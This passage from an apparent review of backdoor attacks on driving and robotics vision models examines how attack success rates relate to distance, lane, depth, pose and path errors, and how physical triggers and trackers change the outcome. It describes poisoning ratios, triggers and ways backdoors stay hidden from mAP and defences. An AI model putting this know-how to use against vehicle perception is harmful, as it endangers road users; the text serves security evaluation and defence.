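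The researchers varied the model and the poisoning ratio across the 54 detectors, and both changed ASR considerably. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, ASR was 31.3% for the smallest YOLOv10 model and 87.3% for the largest they used. But the offset was 5 metres in every case. A different offset would have produced a different error at the same ASR. The next table shows this for an attack that succeeds on every car, with the same ordinary errors of plus or minus 1.7 metres.

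| Offset chosen by the attacker | Resulting errors | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.7 m and −1.7 m | 1.7 m |
| 1 m | +2.7 m and −0.7 m | 1.7 m |
| 2 m | +3.7 m and +0.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 5 m | +6.7 m and +3.3 m | 5.0 m |
| 10 m | +11.7 m and +8.3 m | 10.0 m |

The backdoor adds 1 metre to the estimated distance of every car, but the mean absolute error (MAE) stays at 1.7 metres. The average signed error would reveal the shift because it keeps the direction of each error, and it rises from 0 to 1 metre.

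An attack with a 10-metre offset and an ASR of only 50% would have an MAE of about 5.9 metres, higher than that of any detector in the experiment. The attack might be harder to train or easier to notice in the labels, since a 10-metre shift halves the height of a box at 10 metres.

The experiment therefore shows only that, for one attack with a fixed offset tested on one distance model, a higher ASR went with a larger average error. A reader who knew the offset and the ordinary error could have predicted the results fairly well from ASR. If successful attacks produce an average error of 5 metres and failed ones keep the ordinary error, the expected MAE for the three detectors is 2.8, 3.8 and 4.9 metres, compared with measured values of 2.56, 3.63 and 5.5.

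The paper also expresses the damage as a multiple of the ordinary error, and gives two figures. The MAE rises 3.3-fold in one place, from 1.67 to 5.51 metres, and 3.1-fold in another, where the ASR is 96% and the error is about 5 metres. The two figures probably describe different detectors. Such multiples are a poor measure of danger, because a more accurate distance model with an ordinary error of 0.5 metres would show a tenfold increase under the same 5-metre shift.

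### Whether mean average precision misses the attack

Shahzad and colleagues argue that mean average precision (mAP) cannot reveal ShrinkBox. Their claim is largely true for ordinary images, as it is for most backdoors. It is weaker for triggered images, because it depends on scoring the detector against the attacker's shrunken labels.

Even by that standard, the scores on triggered and ordinary images were close only when the poisoning ratio was at least 5%. At a ratio of 1%, average precision (AP) for cars was 15.3 percentage points lower on triggered images for YOLOv9t, 8.2 for YOLOv9s and 6.8 for YOLOv9m. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few altered cars for the detectors to learn the shrunken boxes well. At ratios above 10% to 20%, the detectors scored higher on triggered images than on ordinary ones.

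The paper's best-known result, an ASR of 96% at a poisoning ratio of 4%, is just below the 5% limit. The introduction nevertheless describes the mAP difference for an attack with this success rate as negligible.

Scoring against the true labels would give a different result. If the demonstration box with 34% less area is centred inside the true box, its IoU is 0.66, which passes four of the ten standard thresholds. A detector that was otherwise perfect but shrank every car's box by this much would have an AP of 40% averaged over all ten thresholds, but 100% at the 0.5 threshold alone.

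Because the shrinkage varies with distance, so does the effect on the score. The table assumes that the detector reproduces the shrunken labels exactly.

| Distance | IoU with the true box | Thresholds passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.44 | 0 |
| 20 m | 0.64 | 3 |
| 30 m | 0.73 | 5 |
| 40 m | 0.79 | 6 |
| 50 m | 0.83 | 7 |

Shahzad and colleagues averaged over the ten thresholds, so their own score would have fallen sharply if they had used the true labels. KITTI's official rules are also fairly strict, requiring a detected car to overlap the true box by 70%, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. Every fully shrunken car closer than about 26 metres would therefore count as missed. The rules also exclude boxes less than 25 pixels tall, so the official score would not cover the most distant cars, whose boxes change least.

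To run this test, a developer would need triggered images with correct labels. Someone who trains and tests on the attacker's data has wrong labels in both sets, which is where the paper's argument is strongest. Checking the annotations by eye might not help, since a box that is 2 pixels too short looks normal, but a Pokéball in the middle of a car is easy to notice in the images.

Other research also suggests that mAP and box placement accuracy can diverge. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested detectors that use laser scans, under attacks that alter the input while the detector is running. For objects that the detectors still recognised, it measured the size, direction and position of the boxes separately. Under one attack, a detector made fewer wrong predictions, but its boxes pointed in badly wrong directions. Under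 another, two detectors lost most of their mAP but placed the remaining boxes fairly accurately. These attacks were not backdoors, but the results support reporting placement errors alongside mAP.

### From a wrong distance to a late warning

Shahzad and colleagues write that a higher error from DECADE is "guaranteed to cause traffic accidents". Their experiment stops at the distance estimate and includes no warning system, driver or brakes. Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that the attack could delay or prevent warnings.

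A simple calculation gives an idea of the possible delay. Collision warnings commonly use the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Reddy and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography*, cite a US standard under which a warning must come when this time falls to 2.4 seconds. If the system always places the car 5 metres too far away but has the right closing speed $v$, the warning comes late by

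$$\frac{5}{v} \text{ seconds}$$

| Closing speed | Distance at a correct warning | Distance at the late warning | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 12 m | 7 m | 1.0 s |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 24 m | 19 m | 0.5 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 48 m | 43 m | 0.25 s |

The delay is longest at low closing speeds. Below about 2.1 metres per second, or 7.5 km/h, the cars would touch before the warning came. At higher speeds the warning would still come, but the attack would leave the driver less time to react. Whether a quarter of a second matters depends on the driver, the road and the brakes.

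A larger distance error does not always cause a longer delay. Suppose a different backdoor made every box a third shorter. A car 30 metres away would appear 45 metres away, an error of 15 metres. If the system also calculated closing speed from the boxes, a true speed of 10 metres per second would appear as 15. The calculated time to collision would be 45/15 = 3 seconds, the same as the correct 30/10. ShrinkBox's constant 5-metre offset is a smaller distance error, but it would change the calculated time to 35/10 = 3.5 seconds and delay the warning by half a second.

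Some systems never calculate a distance. *Forward collision warning with a single camera* (Dagan, Mano and colleagues, 2004) describes one that computes the time to contact directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image. ShrinkBox would affect this calculation because it removes a larger percentage of the box as the car gets closer. If the percentage were constant, the box would still grow at the right relative rate and the calculation would not change. The MAE of a distance estimate would be the wrong measure of harm for such a system.

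These examples assume that the trigger works in every frame. If the box switched between its true and shrunken sizes, the car would seem to jump back and forth by 5 metres, and the effect would depend on how the software smooths its estimates. The system built by Reddy and Liu uses a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. Such a filter would reduce the effect of an isolated jump, but not that of a steady offset.

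*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, notes that real vehicles may also contain safeguards that simplified tests leave out. Apollo, an open-source driving system, smooths the paths of detected objects before predicting where they will go, and may make no prediction for an object that is moving too slowly. In one of the review's examples, an attack that relies on small errors around a parked car would fail because Apollo would not predict the car's movement. ShrinkBox has not been tested against such safeguards, so its 5-metre error describes DECADE's output and is only a starting point for estimating the danger on the road.

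## Lanes, depth, pose and other measured quantities

Many vision models output a quantity instead of a label, such as the position of a lane marking, the distance to a car or the rotation of an object. As with shrunken boxes, the attack success rate (ASR) for such a model depends on a tolerance the researchers choose. ASR and average error tend to rise together when success means an output near a distant target chosen by the attacker, but they may not when any error above a threshold counts as a success. In one study of object positions, ASR was 100% for every backdoored model, although the share of outputs that matched the attacker's target ranged from 4% to 98%.

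### Lane detection and the rotation angle

A lane detector marks each lane boundary in an image as a series of points, which steering software uses to keep the car in its lane. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes its backdoor as the first for this kind of model. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones in the next lane, one standing and one lying on its side. In the altered training images, the annotated boundary led in the wrong direction.

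They first tried to measure the attack with an ASR. For each boundary, they calculated accuracy $a$, the share of predicted points within a set distance of the true ones. The trigger's effect is the relative fall in accuracy, and an image counts as a success if this fall reaches a preset threshold $\epsilon$:

$$D = \frac{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{triggered}}}{a_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{\text{images with } D \ge \epsilon}{\text{all images}}$$

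The resulting rates were very low for all four detectors, although the researchers had inspected the test images and found that the attack worked on most of them. They attribute this to two problems with the measure. Nobody can justify a particular value of $\epsilon$ in advance, and the calculation includes every boundary in the image, while the attack affects only the car's own lane.

Suppose an image contains four lane boundaries and the detector normally places 95% of the points on each correctly. The trigger moves one boundary so far that all its points are wrong. Average accuracy falls from 95% to 71%, a relative fall of 25%. If the attack must cause a 50% fall to count as successful, it fails on this image, even if the car would now steer into oncoming traffic. In a real test, the average accuracy of one backdoored detector, SCNN, fell by a similar proportion on triggered images, from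 94.40% to 70.47%.

The formula produces a separate $D$ for each boundary, and Han and colleagues do not explain how they combine these values into a single verdict. Averaging them or requiring every boundary to pass would explain the low rates, but requiring only one to pass would not. Scoring only the boundaries of the car's own lane would have removed the dilution, and reporting ASR at several thresholds would have made the results less dependent on any one value. The paper's introduction mentions a success rate of about 96% but does not define it.

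Han and colleagues instead measured the angle between the direction in which the car should travel and the direction implied by the detected lane. If $P_s$ is the car's position, $P_g$ the correct destination and $P_t$ the predicted one, the rotation angle is

$$\alpha = \arccos \frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\|\,\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\|}$$

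Each destination is the midpoint between the far ends of the lane's two boundaries. The table shows average angles on 50 ordinary images and the same 50 images with triggers. The figures for backdoored detectors are averages over five versions, each trained on 3,626 images, of which between 20 and 100 were altered.

| Detector | No backdoor, with trigger | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, with trigger |
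|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 0.8° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 0.6° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 0.5° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 2.7° | 24.0° |

Even 20 altered images produced average angles of 15.8° to 24.6°. In another version of the attack, the altered images looked normal and had correct annotations until the training software shrank them, which revealed a different road with a trigger on it. This version produced average angles of 21.3° to 34.9°.

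The angle shows the size of the error much better than their ASR does, but it doesn't show how often errors occur. An average of 24° could mean 24° in every image, or 48° in half of them and 0° in the rest. The angle also has no sign, so it can't distinguish a lane that bends towards oncoming traffic from one that bends towards the verge. The dataset labels lanes by their positions in the image, and if the angle is calculated directly from these labels, perspective makes it different from the angle through which the car would turn.

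Han and colleagues also tested the backdoor on a small unmanned ground vehicle made by Weston Robot and on a car running Baidu's Apollo driving software, in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one run, the ground vehicle detected a right turn as a left turn, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. The paper illustrates individual runs but doesn't report the number of attempts or the average deviation, so these tests show that the attack can cause a crash, but not how often it would.

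### Lane positions as targets

Later researchers returned to ASR. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, argue that a larger angle doesn't necessarily mean a better attack, because the attacker wants the lanes in particular places. Their attack, BadLANE, uses patches of brown pixels that resemble mud on the road or the camera lens. Its ASR is the share of the attacker's lane points that the detector reproduces to within 20 pixels:

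$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{points within 20 pixels of the attacker's labels}}{\text{all points in the attacker's labels}}$$

In the main experiment, the attacker wanted every lane to move 60 pixels sideways, so a successful point is between 40 and 80 pixels from its correct position. The same pixel shift is a larger distance on the road when the point is farther ahead. Suppose a lane 3.7 metres wide spans 740 pixels just in front of the car and 148 pixels farther up the road. A 60-pixel shift is then 0.3 metres at the near point and 1.5 metres at the far one.

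BadLANE's average ASR over a range of weather conditions and trigger positions was between 83.35% and 95.16%, depending on the detector. These figures should be compared with a baseline, because attacks that seem to have failed also score above 50%. A plain white patch scored between 52.6% and 52.9% on PolyLaneNet in all nine test conditions. A detector that ignored the trigger should score close to zero, since its points would be about 60 pixels from the attacker's. The white patch may score higher because the scoring program also counts a match wherever neither the label nor the prediction contains a lane point. If an attack that does nothing scores 53%, BadLANE's 83.35% on the same detector is only about 65% of the way from that baseline to 100%.

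The baseline is higher still for attacks that straighten curved lanes. On LaneATT, the white patch had an average ASR of 93.20% for straightening, close to BadLANE's 93.32%. For making lanes disappear, the white patch had an ASR of 28.23% and BadLANE 96.87%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that straightening may be easy to achieve, or that the detector's output may be much the same with and without the trigger. Where a road is nearly straight, a correct detection is already within 20 pixels of the attacker's target, so the ASR can be high even when there is almost no error.

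Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the intended error. Changing the sideways shift had a negligible effect on ASR, although it changed how far the lanes moved. Larger rotations lowered ASR, probably in part because some detectors are less able to represent sharply rotated lanes. Ranking these attacks by ASR would therefore put the smaller rotations first. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, likewise fix the shift and rotation in advance. They place the trigger where the detector is most sensitive and report an average improvement of 10.87% in success rate. Because the target is fixed, this improvement means only that the attack reaches it more often.

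BadLANE's driving tests counted an attack as successful if a small robot left its lane, rather than using a pixel tolerance. The robot drove along a straight model road indoors at 1 km/h. It left its lane in 4 of 60 runs without a trigger, 55 of 60 with mud stickers on the road and 49 of 60 with dirt on the lens. Leaving the lane is closer to a real consequence than the position of a lane point, but the success rate still doesn't measure how far the robot strayed.

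### Option prices and gaze direction

In the option-pricing attack of Li and colleagues, a high ASR went with a large error, but after a defence, a low ASR might not mean a small error. The researchers removed suspicious training examples and retrained the network, which reduced the mean absolute error (MAE) on triggered inputs from 4.16 to 2.54 price units. They do not report the new ASR. If the overpricing shrank by the same proportion in every case, the network would still overprice each option by about 30%, down from 50%, but ASR would drop from 96.54% to zero because only overpricing of 40% to 60% counts as a success.

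Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks*, do not use a tolerance. They study models that estimate where a person is looking or how their head is turned, which could be part of a system that monitors a driver's attention. The attacker wants the model to output one fixed direction for everyone when the trigger is present. Instead of ASR, the researchers report the output's average distance from this target and, separately, its average distance from the correct answer.

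In four attacks on gaze estimation, the model's output was on average between 0.72 and 3.25 degrees from the attacker's target, so the least precise attack missed by more than four times as much as the most precise. The distance from the true gaze direction hardly varied, from 14.40 to 15.90 degrees. When the target is far from the true direction, moving an output that is already near the target even closer has little effect on the size of the error.

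The next table shows the effect of several defences on one of these attacks, whose trigger is a slight warp of the image. DRMGuard is the researchers' own defence. Fine-tuning retrains the model on correct data. Fine-pruning and ANP were developed for classifiers.

| Defence | Average distance from attacker's target | Average distance from true direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31° | 15.90° |
| Fine-pruning | 6.68° | 16.82° |
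| ANP | 4.92° | 13.13° |
| Fine-tuning | 13.96° | 4.32° |
| DRMGuard | 15.36° | 3.29° |

Fine-pruning made the attack miss its target by five times as much, but the average error also rose slightly. If success had meant an output within 3 degrees of the target, ASR would probably have fallen sharply and fine-pruning would have looked like a good defence. DRMGuard and ordinary fine-tuning improved both measures.

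### Depth maps

A depth-estimation model assigns a distance to every pixel of an image. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (*BadDepth*, 2025) attached a patch to the car ahead and trained models to leave that car out of the depth map. They measured the attack by the share of the car's pixels whose estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the correct depth, so a lower share means a stronger attack.

Subtracting this share from 100% gives the share of pixels whose depth is sufficiently wrong, which is close to an ASR. For a car 20 metres away, a pixel counts as correct if its estimated depth is between 16 and 25 metres. Estimates of 26 metres and 80 metres affect the score equally.

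The researchers also printed the trigger and put it on a real car. They had no measured depths for these scenes, so they reported how much the trigger changed the model's estimate. The table compares this change with the share of wrong pixels in the digital test.

| Model | Car's pixels with wrong depth, digital test | Change in estimated depth, printed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BTS | 72.6% | 10.23 |
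| DCDepth | 67.1% | 11.46 |
| IEBins | 80.1% | 12.34 |
| NeWCRFs | 83.3% | 13.86 |

The paper gives no unit for the last column. The models rank in nearly the same order on both measures, except that DCDepth has the smallest share of wrong pixels but a larger change than BTS. This is weak evidence that the measures agree, because the images differ and there are only four models.

The paper's measures diverge more clearly on ordinary images without triggers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the backdoor does not affect normal performance, because the scores stay very close to those of the clean models. The threshold score, which is the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, fell by no more than one percentage point. But the root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight, rose by 37% to 60%. For NeWCRFs, the threshold score fell from 97.4% to 96.4% while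 the error rose from 2.13 to 3.41 metres. A small number of very wrong pixels could explain this, because the threshold score counts each of them once, however wrong it is.

### Object position and rotation

To pick up an object, a robot needs to know the object's pose, which is its position in three dimensions and its rotation about three axes. *6DAttack* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) backdoors models that estimate poses. The trigger is a virtual or real object, such as a Rubik's cube or a toy banana, and the attacker wants it to make the model report a particular wrong pose.

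Their definition of ASR, however, does not mention that target. An attack succeeds if the estimate is wrong by all four of these standards:

- The points on the object's surface are off by more than a tenth of its diameter on average.
- The position is off by more than 5 centimetres.
- The rotation is off by more than 5 degrees.
- The object's outline points, projected back into the image, are off by more than 5 pixels.

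Requiring all four keeps many ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks. A PVNet model without a backdoor failed the surface-point test on 62% of ordinary images of a toy cat, but the paper gives it an ASR of zero.

The paper reports results for 26 combinations of model, object, trigger and poisoning ratio, and ASR is 100% in all of them. A separate measure is how often the output matches the attacker's target, with the same tolerance of a tenth of the object's diameter. The table gives five of the combinations.

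| Model and object | Poisoning ratio | ASR | Outputs that match the attacker's pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFusion, cracker box | 5% | 100% | 56.23% |
| DenseFusion, cracker box | 15% | 100% | 97.70% |
| PoseDiffusion, apple | 5% | 100% | 70.79% |
| PVNet, cat with virtual trigger | 5% | 100% | 3.67% |
| PVNet, cat with virtual trigger | 20% | 100% | 10.46% |

The attacker has good control over the cracker box's pose but almost none over the cat's. Guo and colleagues report that some of the remaining outputs are unpredictable and that in other cases the model returns no valid pose. An attacker who controls the pose could steer a robot arm's gripper towards a chosen spot, while a missing pose might only make the robot stop.

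Even the share of outputs that match the attacker's target depends on the tolerance. For the cracker box at a 15% ratio, 97.70% of outputs match the attacker's pose by the surface-point test, but only 53.66% are within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees of it.

The paper does not report the average error in centimetres or degrees. An ASR of 100% means that every valid estimate is off by more than 5 centimetres, but the typical error could be 6 centimetres or 60. This also makes the defence results hard to interpret. When the researchers retrained a backdoored model on clean data, its outputs moved away from the attacker's target but ASR did not change. They conclude that the backdoor survives in a different form. However, the error might have become much smaller, because ASR stays at 100% until the errors in some estimates fall below at least one of the four limits.

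### Predicted paths

Trajectory-prediction software forecasts where nearby road users will go over the next few seconds, so a self-driving car can plan around them. Researchers measure its errors as the distance between predicted and actual positions, either averaged over the path or at its final point.

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) reports these distances but no ASR. The trigger is the movement of another vehicle, such as one braking behind the car whose path the model is predicting. One attack is meant to make the model predict that this car will brake, and another that it will turn right.

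With 5% of the training scenes altered, the braking attack increased the average error from 3.5 to 6.7 metres and the final error from 8.1 to 16.4 metres. The turning attack increased the average error only from 3.5 to 4.6 metres and the final error from about 8 to 11.7 metres. Both attacks used the same poisoning ratio, so the choice of false path probably explains much of the difference.

The model did not follow the attacker's paths very closely. Its average distance from the braking path was about the same as its ordinary error of 3.5 metres, and that distance stayed above 2 metres even when every training scene contained the trigger. If success had required predictions to be within 2 metres of the attacker's path, the ASR would probably have been low, even though the average error had nearly doubled.

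Trajectory models often predict several possible paths, and the standard score uses only the one closest to the true path. Messaoud and colleagues point out that this can help hide a backdoor. If the backdoor changes only the other paths, the score on ordinary scenes stays the same, even though a cautious car might react to any of the predicted paths.

*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) defines a success rate. An attack succeeds if the backdoored model's error on a triggered scene is more than 1 metre larger than a clean model's error on the same scene. The comparison removes errors that the clean model would also have made.

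The researchers base the threshold on the width of roads and cars. A car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre of free space on each side. But displacement error also includes errors along the road, so a prediction that puts a car 2 metres too far ahead in its own lane also counts as a successful attack.

An attacker without access to the victim's model uses a substitute model to design the trigger. The paper tests four prediction models on the Argoverse dataset, each with three substitutes. The table shows one result for each prediction model, with success and error both based on the average distance along the path.

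| Model attacked | Success rate | Average error with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 91.11% | 3.67 m |
| LaneGCN | 89.24% | 2.92 m |
| TNT | 87.39% | 2.76 m |
| MMTransformer | 78.55% | 3.16 m |

MMTransformer has the lowest success rate but the second-largest error. Across all 12 combinations, the correlation between success rate and average error is about 0.5, so a higher rate usually goes with a larger error, but with many exceptions. This correlation is uncertain because the combinations share the same few models.

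The same predictions can also have different success rates depending on which error is measured. For LaPred, a model tested on another dataset, the rate was 76.98% when the 1-metre threshold applied to the average error and 93.12% when it applied to the final error. Errors usually grow towards the end of a predicted path, so the final error exceeds the threshold in more cases.

### When the rate follows the size of the error

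A simple case shows why the success criterion matters so much. An attacker wants a system to overestimate a distance by 10 metres. One researcher counts an attack as successful if the error is within 2 metres of this target, and another counts any error of at least 1 metre. Suppose the trigger produces the same error in every test case:

| Error in every case | ASR, within 2 m of the target | ASR, at least 1 m |
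|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0% | 100% |
| 10 m | 100% | 100% |
| 7 m | 0% | 100% |
| 1.1 m | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 m | 0% | 0% |

With the target rule, ASR tracks the average error only if the backdoor either works fully or not at all, because each additional success then replaces an ordinary error with one of about 10 metres. The box-shrinking attack in *ShrinkBox* comes close to this all-or-nothing pattern, as do the option-pricing attacks before any defence. If the backdoor works partially or overshoots, as in the rows for 7 and 15 metres, the error is large but the target rule does not count it as a success.

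The threshold rule catches those cases, but a defence that reduced the error from 15 metres to 1.1 would leave the attack success rate at 100%. Reducing it from 1.1 metres to 0.9 would appear to eliminate the attack.

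## Physical triggers and driving systems

Most published success rates for backdoored detectors come from images with triggers that researchers added in software. When the trigger is a real object, the attack success rate (ASR) can drop to almost nothing or stay close to 100%, depending largely on how the attacker trained the model. The effect of missed objects on a car's driving varies as widely. In one set of simulations, the car stopped at every stop sign even though its detector missed the sign up to 71% of the time. After the researchers redesigned the attacks, the car failed to stop in about 70% of runs.

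### Digital triggers and real signs

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used physical objects as triggers in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, filming traffic signs and vehicles from moving cars and drones. In the traffic-sign attacks, they wanted the detector to mistake eight kinds of sign, including stop signs and 80 km/h limits, for a 110 km/h limit. In the vehicle attack, they wanted it to label cars as motorcycles.

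They found that adding triggers digitally to the training images, which works well against classifiers, did not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors. Their own method, MORPHING (called Morph in *BadDet+*), succeeded. It inserts pictures of objects with physical triggers into empty parts of the training images.

*BadDet+* tested Morph and other attacks on the real signs from that study. The table shows the ASR for making signs disappear, averaged over three trigger positions. UBA Box only alters the training data, by deleting the boxes of objects with the trigger, while the BadDet+ attack also requires the attacker to control training.

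| Detector | BadDet+, digital | BadDet+, real signs | UBA Box, digital | UBA Box, real signs | Morph, digital | Morph, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.77% | 59.59% | 59.02% | 14.54% | 13.21% | 15.22% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.90% | 61.95% | 4.21% | 0.53% | 12.89% | 7.72% |
| DINO | 97.75% | 85.16% | 94.40% | 70.28% | 64.29% | 54.87% |
| YOLOv5 | 92.95% | 65.56% | 65.05% | 35.50% | 54.37% | 50.65% |

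The BadDet+ attack's success rate fell by 13 to 34 percentage points on real signs, but the attack still hid most of them. Morph's rates changed much less, probably because its training images already contained pictures of physical triggers. Morph's rates were also low to begin with, so a small drop does not mean that an attack is strong.

Any undetected sign counts as a successful attack here, so the 0.53% rate for Faster R-CNN with UBA Box means that this detector almost never missed a real sign for ordinary reasons. If the BadDet+ version also rarely missed signs for such reasons, the backdoor caused nearly all of its 61.95% success rate.

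The drop from digital to real triggers may have causes besides the trigger itself. The digital tests used a separate collection of street images, so the signs, cameras and backgrounds differed too.

A lower digital attack success rate sometimes came with a higher rate on real signs. When *BadDet+* trained FCOS with triggers in random positions instead of fixed ones, the digital rate fell from 93.77% to 83.68%, but the rate on real signs rose from 59.59% to 62.25%. The same happened with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, although the gains on real signs were only one to three points.

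The results for class changes partly contradict Doan and colleagues' conclusion. The older attack from *BadDet*, which alters only data and uses digital triggers, had an ASR of 79.8% to 94.1% on the real signs, compared with 42.1% to 76.7% for Morph. The true detection rates given earlier show that Faster R-CNN nearly always output the correct label as well, while YOLOv5 failed to do so on most signs. Digital poisoning can therefore work on real signs, at least with some detectors.

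### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) tried to train a detector to miss anyone wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which they bought online for about $3.50. They photographed volunteers in the shirt, annotated everyone except the wearer, and added these images to a standard training set, where they made up about 3% of the total.

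The tests used 19 videos (about 11,800 frames) of people sitting indoors, walking outside, leaving an underground car park and playing basketball. A frame counted as a success if no box overlapped the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5. The averages below cover 16 videos, excluding two extra videos of crowds and one in which the wearer walks away from the camera and the bear is out of sight.

| Detector | Attacker's control | Average ASR |
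|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Data only | 97.9% |
| YOLOv4 | Data only | 98.6% |
| CenterNet | Data only | 99.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | Data only | 14.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | Data and training | 94.0% |

The 14.3% average for Faster R-CNN comes mainly from two videos at the car park entrance, with rates of 89.16% and 80.75%. A third video of the same scene had a rate of 5.21%, and the median over all 16 videos was 4.2%. An average over a few videos can poorly predict the rate in another video.

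The backdoor was fairly specific to the shirt. When the wearer walked away with the bear out of sight, the detector missed the person in only 5 of 661 frames. Three blue shirts with other pictures produced rates of 0.42%, 14.5% and 0%. Ma and colleagues attribute the 14.5% to the training data, which included shirts in other colours but no blue shirts with other pictures.

The results for people who turn around are harder to interpret. In one video the wearer turns in a full circle, and according to the paper, detection returns to normal when the bear is out of view. Yet CenterNet has an ASR of 100% for that video. CenterNet may also have missed the person from behind, or the calculation may have excluded those frames.

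The backdoor also weakened when Ma and colleagues trained the CenterNet model further to recognise elephants and stop signs. Its average ASR fell from 98.95% to 78.54%. Someone who adapts a downloaded model through ordinary retraining may therefore reduce a backdoor without removing it.

### Why some attacks work with real objects

The T-shirt study used training photographs of the actual trigger, which show how it folds, tilts and changes colour in different light. Most of the attacks in *BadDet+* used a digital square for training instead. The choice of photographs also matters. When Ma and colleagues added only 50 images with poor lighting or distant people, the average ASR for YOLOv3 rose from 85.88% to 97.88%, and the ASR in one basketball video rose from 58.17% to 100%.

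But poisoning the training data with real photographs is not enough for every detector. Faster R-CNN learns to separate objects from background by randomly sampling regions of each image. The altered labels turn the T-shirt wearer into background, but Ma and colleagues point out that the sample often leaves out the regions around that person. They changed the training to include these regions more often and to make the wearer's visual features resemble those of a blank area. The poisoned photographs stayed the same, so most of the increase in attack success rate from 14.3% to 94.0% came from controlling the training.

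UBA Box had an ASR of only 4.21% on Faster R-CNN even with digital triggers, so its failure on real signs is weak evidence that physical triggers are harder to use.

A physical trigger may also be more robust if its appearance is simple. Yin and colleagues used patches of a chosen temperature against thermal cameras and report a highest ASR of 98.21% in digital tests and 98.38% in physical tests at a traffic intersection and a car park. Because these are the highest results in each setting, they do not show how much ASR typically changes between digital and physical tests. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) instead varies the trigger's size during training to match objects at different distances, and trains the model to respond to the trigger despite simulated visual noise.

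The short distances tested limit what these results imply for driving. The people in the T-shirt videos were at most about 10 metres from the camera. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop when it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it would have to detect the person from farther away than the videos tested. The bear is much smaller in the image at that distance, so the detector might find the person normally, and the shirt would then take effect only after the car had started braking.

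The digital sign tests in *BadDet+* have a similar limit. The trigger is a tenth as wide as the sign, and the researchers discard triggers smaller than 4 pixels. If a sign is 75 centimetres wide and the camera has a focal length of 700 pixels, the trigger reaches 4 pixels only when the sign is about 13 metres away. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, it reaches that size at about 37 metres. The same backdoor might therefore act early enough with one camera and too late with another.

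### Where the 98% figure comes from

Nearly three quarters of the works surveyed by Shen and colleagues tested only the component, not the whole driving system. Shen and colleagues warn that an attack may fool a detector up to 98% of the time without affecting tracking. Jia and colleagues calculated this figure from the settings of a common tracker, not from a driving test.

An attack that hides the object in 59 of every 60 frames has an ASR of 98.3%. But a tracker that deletes an object only after 60 misses in a row (two seconds of video) never deletes this one, because each detection restarts the count.

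An attack can succeed with an ASR below 98%. If a trigger hides a car for only two consecutive seconds of a ten-second approach, its ASR is 20%, but the tracker still deletes the car. As in the earlier consecutive-frame calculation, the order of the misses matters as much as their number.

The 60-frame rule also applies only to objects the tracker already follows. To start following an object, the tracker needs six detections in a row. Suppose a trigger hides a person in 80% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The chance of six consecutive detections within two seconds is about 0.3%, so the tracker would almost never start following the person. But if it were already following the person, the chance of 60 misses in a row would be about 1 in 650,000.

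A backdoor is therefore much more dangerous if it works from the moment the object comes into view. Someone in the T-shirt who steps out from behind a parked van might never enter the tracker's list, but someone the detector has already found from a distance would stay on the list for a while.

Moving an object's box can disrupt tracking more than removing it. Jia and colleagues designed an attack that erases the true box and draws a false one slightly to the side. The tracker treats the false box as the same object and calculates the wrong speed and direction. When the true box returns, it may be too far from the predicted position for the tracker to match the two. In tests on 20 video clips, attacking three consecutive frames this way succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. Three frames last a tenth of a second, so an ASR averaged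 over the whole video would be very low.

### Stop signs in a driving simulator

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether such errors change what a car does. They studied adversarial patches, which are designed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor trigger works because the attacker has altered the model's training.

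The researchers printed full-size stop signs with patches from three earlier attacks and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors found each sign at each distance, then reproduced these rates in a driving simulator with tracking, planning and control software. The simulation was closed-loop, so the car's movements affected what it detected next. The car approached the sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour (40, 48 or 56 km/h), with ten runs for each combination.

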